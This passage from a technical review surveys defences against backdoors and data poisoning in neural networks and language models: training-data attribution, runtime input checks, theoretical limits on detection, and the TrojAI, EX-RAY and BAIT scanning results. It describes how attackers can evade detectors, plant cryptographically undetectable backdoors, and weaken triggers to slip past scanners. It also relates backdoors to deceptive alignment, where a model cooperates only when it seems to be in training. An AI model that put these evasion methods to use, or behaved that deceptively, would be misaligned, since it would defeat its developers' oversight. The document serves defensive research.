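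Saturation would probably be a bigger problem as well. MAGIC measures effects around the full training set, with every poisoned example present, and its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed. If half the poisoned examples already saturate a backdoor, all of them saturate it further, and removing any one would change almost nothing.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed to attribute many outputs. One backward pass can give the effect of every training example on any weighted sum of outputs, and they reconstruct the effects on each output from a limited number of such sums. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the full calculation reached a correlation of 0.91 with retraining, but the correlation was only 0.45 with a fifth as many passes.

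The detector's objective depends on the total effect on a chosen set of images, so a defender who already suspects a particular set could estimate its strength in roughly one pass, which takes less computation than finding the set.

Attribution is also difficult for language models. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic and applied MAGIC to the whole run. The numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance. The method was accurate over short stretches of training, usually 100 steps or fewer.

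Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other training runs, even with the same data, although patterns for whole categories of data did. This matters for a defence that deletes examples and retrains, because retraining is a different run. Datamodels avoid the problem by averaging over many models, which is also why they need so much computation.

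### Tracing a known failure

Attribution is much easier when the defender has already seen the backdoor activate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a trigger word and an altered response. They then used prompts that activated the backdoor to look for the training examples responsible.

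Their method, RepT, compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and by how that state would have to change to produce the response. On average, at least 99.9% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were poisoned. The best of six established methods based on gradients with respect to the model's weights reached 9.8%, compared with the 5% expected from picking at random.

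The result is impressive, but RepT solves a different problem from the one in "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks". It starts from a prompt that already produces the bad behaviour, so it can help to clean up after an incident but cannot discover an unknown trigger. In this test, all the poisoned examples and test prompts began with the same trigger word, so a simple text search might have found many of the poisoned examples. RepT also relies on internal representations, which an attacker may be able to manipulate.

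Gradient methods can do better on other tasks. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure program code. They compared the gradients of training examples with those of the models' harmful answers, and tested whether insecure code scored higher than closely matched secure code. The AUROC was 60.4% for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model. Their method can process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips, but it too needs examples of the bad behaviour to start from.

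These faster methods may not be able to replace datamodels in the detector, although Khaddaj and colleagues suggested TRAK for that purpose. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods and found low agreement between those based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words, with the degree of agreement depending on the task. The methods evidently do not all estimate the same quantity when they measure "influence". Lemma 1 needs weights that predict the result of retraining, and a similarity score like RepT's is not presented as such a prediction.

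### Flagging inputs at runtime

Attribution can also be used to check individual inputs while a model is in use. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this with a small set of trusted examples instead of the training data. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss, a measure of error, changes on the new input and on the trusted examples. If the model handles the input in the usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on some of the trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that something else, such as a trigger, produced the output.

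On a standard collection of image backdoors with 5% of the data poisoned, the researchers' best version for checking inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best competing defence. The rating rises as attacks succeed less often and falls as the model loses accuracy, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the ratings were only 0.63 and 0.59. On language models, the AUROC was at least 98%, even for a model that the researchers had trained so that detectors that inspect internal activity would miss its backdoor.

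Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold for rejecting images that gave the best rating, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do. The method also takes more computation than a simple check of the model's internal activity. It does at least make explicit its main assumption that someone must supply examples on which the model is known to work normally.

### Whether effects add up

Datamodels are linear, so they treat the effect of a group of training examples as the sum of the individual effects. This fails when the effect saturates. Suppose ten training images carry a trigger and any one of them is enough to teach it to the model. In a random half of the data, a given image matters only if the other nine are all absent, which happens about once in 512 cases. If a working backdoor raises the output by 1, each image gets a weight of about 0.002. The linear formula then predicts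 that removing all ten would lower the output by 0.02, but the actual drop would be 1. With subsets of 30% of the data, each image's weight is about 0.04, roughly twenty times larger, which is why smaller subsets made experiment 2 succeed.

Removal tests by Ilyas and colleagues showed that adding up the effects of individual training examples predicts their combined effect well for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Recent work on language models suggests that the effects of poisoned examples may not add up as neatly.

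*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples were poisoned. An attack's strength therefore depends on more than its trigger and the number of poisoned examples. The eight results in the 2023 paper may be weak evidence about what would happen if different images were poisoned with the same triggers and at the same rates. The 3% to 80% range does not by itself refute additivity, because some examples may have larger weights than others.

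*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can bring out a backdoor that the poisoned examples barely produce by themselves, which is harder to reconcile with a linear formula. A datamodel gives an example the same weight whatever else is in the training set. Weights estimated from random subsets of the final dataset at least average over the data that the example will be trained alongside. Weights from a batch that a developer examined separately do not, so a batch that looks harmless could produce a backdoor once the developer combines it with other data. The developer would have to repeat the attribution on the combined dataset, and again after every substantial change to it.

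## How far a trained model can be checked for backdoors

Khaddaj and colleagues' detector cannot help someone who has only a finished model and must decide whether to trust it.

### A limit on universal detection

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) treats this decision as a statistical test. Clean training examples follow a distribution P₀, and backdoored ones follow another distribution, P_b. With equal probability, the attacker either leaves the N training examples alone or replaces a fraction γ of them with backdoored ones. The detector must determine which happened. Because the two cases are equally likely, guessing gives an error rate of 50%. A universal detector must keep its error rate below some level α for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b.

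Four types of detector differ in what they know:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean examples |
| 1 | The training set and some clean examples |
| 2 | The training set and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | The training set, P₀ and the backdoor distribution P_b |

Each type can do at least as well as the one above it in the table, because anyone with the training set can train the model themselves, and anyone who knows P₀ can generate as many clean examples as they like. So if Type 2 detection is impossible, detection from the model alone is impossible too.

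The two distributions have to differ, or there would be nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the set 𝒳 of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%. If 𝒳 is finite, the detector needs a training set of at least

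N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼(log 2α)² + (β|𝒳| − 1) log(1/2α) ).

When 𝒳 is large, this bound is roughly the square root of β|𝒳| log(1/2α). A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the detector would need more than 10^3697 training images, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Even for Adult, a table of census records, the bound is about a billion examples. The bound is low only for tiny datasets such as Iris, a table of flower measurements, where it is about ten.

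A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that every possible image is equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker picks a random thousandth of them and uses only those. Someone who knows P₀ but not the attacker's selection sees a list of unrelated images whether they come from clean data or from the attacker. The only clue is that the attacker's images start to repeat sooner. As with shared birthdays in a group, repeats become likely once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of images being drawn from.

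A Type 3 detector would find this attack easily because it knows the selection. If 1% of 50,000 images are poisoned, about 550 of them are in the attacker's selection, compared with about 50 in a clean dataset. The missing information is therefore about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues argued by example that a defender needs assumptions about the data or the attack. Pichler and colleagues prove this and show that even perfect knowledge of the clean data is not enough for universal detection. A defender must also assume something about the attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues do when they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature.

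The theorem does not rule out detecting particular kinds of attack. In the simple case above, the poisoned images have nothing in common, so a model could not learn a useful trigger from them. A real trigger has to be a pattern that the model can learn, so a detector can search for such patterns. The limit also disappears if clean and backdoored examples never overlap (β = 0), because a single example that could not occur in clean data then reveals the attack.

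The theorem also covers an attacker who adapts to a particular detector. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that examines the data along only one direction. An attacker who knows that direction can replace about half of 150 training examples with shifted, mislabelled ones, which changes the classifier without changing what the detector measures. A detector that examined a different direction might still catch the attack.

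*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the full model and its training data. The proof covers two training methods based on random features, and the trainer tampers only with the random numbers that these methods use.

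### Judging one input at a time

A defender may have a better chance if they can wait for a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender, using a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1 for each input.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
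2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function but does not know whether it is the original. The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, the attacker could choose the f that outputs 1 on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with one exceptional input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. The defender could only guess which function it was, because the attacker would have removed the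 exception at x* instead of adding one.

When the attacker has to choose f first, the random trigger will almost certainly be an input where f outputs 0. The backdoored function must output 1 there, so the trigger has to be its exceptional input. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor by checking whether the function outputs 1 on the input they received. The random draw breaks the symmetry between the two functions because the attacker can no longer place the original function's exception where it is needed.

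For other classes, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in it outputs 1 on two inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC dimension. If the VC dimension is a million, the defender can do this only when the backdoor changes the output on far fewer than one in a million inputs.

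A rarer backdoor is easier to detect because a function that behaves normally on almost all inputs has to be unusual to make a rare exception, so a defender can learn a more ordinary version and compare the two. Suppose the backdoor changes the output on a fraction ε of inputs. The defender trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled by the function they received. A sample this small has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input whose output was changed. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function they received. If ε is too large, the samples must be so small that the new functions are unreliable.

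The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Where efficient learning is possible, efficient detection is too. But for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which include almost any practical computation, Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. The attacker takes a function with random-looking outputs, flips its output on the trigger, and scrambles the circuit so that the defender can't recognise the exception.

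Detection is more promising for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, changing the tree's answers on very few of them usually requires an exceptionally long series of questions. The defender can look for this by counting the questions the tree asks about the suspicious input, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer, and they would like to see similar defences for other classes of functions.

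### The comparison with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. The original function f corresponds to a fully cooperative model, f* to the deceptive one, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Such inputs are rare in training, so the two models behave almost identically there. Checking individual inputs is reasonable here because developers can monitor a model while it runs.

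The random trigger is the weak part of the analogy between backdoors and deceptive behaviour, as they acknowledge. Deceptive behaviour would depend on the model's architecture and training, and it would not have to appear on a randomly chosen input. They also find learning a replacement function unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might transfer better if it could identify how the model detects that it is in training.

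The result about circuits also applies imperfectly to trained models. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, although trained networks are hard to understand even without it. Developers can also observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot. In the circuit construction, the attacker's secret key would make the trigger easy to find, and records of training might similarly help developers.

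### Scanning models in practice

The largest practical test of model scanning is TrojAI, run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one.

Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models and with a set of reference models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that produces the attacker's output, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew. In 12 rounds on image classifiers, object detectors and smaller language models,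 the best trigger-inversion result had an AUROC between 86% and 96%.

These are good results, but they come from a competition in which the teams had example models from each round and put much effort into tuning for it. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the type of trigger, and adapting a method from images to text took substantial work. Someone who downloads a single model of an unfamiliar kind would probably get a lower AUROC.

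### False alarms from clean models

Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, which doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms. TrojAI's clean models can be used to measure this. In the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds.

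Reese and colleagues suspected that the misjudged models had natural weaknesses resembling triggers. These models had generally received more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately distorted inputs, and in one round half of them came from just one of the 11 datasets. But the researchers did not confirm that the models contained exploitable weaknesses. The detectors may instead have worked poorly on unfamiliar training settings or data.

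A second study searched for weaknesses directly in traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. The researchers optimised patches to make each model misclassify signs. Large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign itself, which most resembled the planted triggers, were less reliable. In backdoored models, some of the most successful small patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. With those excluded, the success rates for clean and backdoored models were similar.

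Clean models therefore have exploitable weaknesses, although these were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues infer from the patch study that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's measurements, yet in their concluding chapter they attribute many false alarms to these weaknesses. The study is poor evidence on this point because only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was misjudged by half the teams, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to explain.

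A third study looked at how ordinary circumstances affect a classifier of satellite images. For example, the classifier's error rate on military facilities changed significantly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The researchers proposed testing whether models with more such weaknesses cause more false alarms, but had not yet done so.

### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

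Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed *EX-RAY* to remove the false alarms while keeping the real detections. EX-RAY starts with a trigger that another scanner, such as ABS, has found to make a model assign pictures of one class to another. It then looks for the smallest set of internal features whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two classes, also swap the model's answers. It does the same for pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets of features overlap heavily, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

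In TrojAI's second round, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a "trigger" that resembled the target class's symbol and wrongly reported a backdoor. EX-RAY can dismiss this trigger because the trigger uses the same features that separate the two signs.

On 276 models with polygon-shaped triggers and 552 clean ones from that round, ABS alone detected 254 backdoors and raised 218 false alarms. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19 but also reduced the detections to 198. Across all the tests on TrojAI and ImageNet models, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but led to up to 30% more missed backdoors.

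Nineteen false alarms among 552 clean models could be too many where backdoors are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 models in an online collection have a backdoor. At the same rates, the scanner would find about seven and raise about 344 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 50 would indicate an actual backdoor.

EX-RAY depends on a planted trigger using different features from those that separate the two classes, so it can miss a trigger if the attacker happens to choose a similar feature. In one missed case, the trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in whether the sign had a red or white border. EX-RAY can also raise false alarms. When two classes are almost identical, a meaningless disturbance may be enough to make the model confuse them, and EX-RAY can wrongly flag it as a planted trigger. Many of the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found have no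 sensible connection with the target class, so EX-RAY might wrongly flag those as well.

An attacker can also exploit the assumption. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model so that pictures with the trigger produced internal activity similar to that of the target class. EX-RAY could still flag this model, but only with settings that also flagged 13 of the 20 clean models. The attack lowered the backdoored model's accuracy to 82%, from 89% in the weakest version of the attack.

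The argument about cats in hats also applies to EX-RAY. The method might identify the hat as planted, but only if the defender's clean pictures show cats without hats, which is outside knowledge about the data.

### Language models

Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. They cite the enormous number of possible inputs and triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Yet four teams achieved an AUROC of 100% in the programme's 2024 round on language models.

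One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the model learns to strongly link each word of that sentence to the next. Adding the first word to ordinary prompts can then make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for one that leads to the same continuation with unusually high probability. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, its average AUROC was 98%, compared with 61% for methods that search for the trigger and output together.

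BAIT's success and the pessimistic verdict concern different attacks. The backdoored models in the 2024 round had fixed trigger phrases and fixed output sentences. A backdoor that makes a model condescending or leads it to write insecure code has no single sentence for BAIT to find.

Even with fixed sentences, an attacker may be able to avoid detection by making the trigger less reliable. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or reach many users, does not need it to work every time. For their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues ran the four perfect detectors on 12 backdoored models that had failed the competition's requirement that every trigger work more than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, though, and in an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the AUROC by a median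 of less than five percentage points.

There is even less evidence on natural backdoors in language models. The programme's study examined only models with planted triggers. In two backdoored versions of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, the trigger word received more attention (the weight a model gives to each word when processing the others) than in a clean version. The researchers used five prompts for each trigger and already knew which word to examine, so this result doesn't show how to find an unknown trigger, planted or natural. The programme's evaluations also left out larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents.
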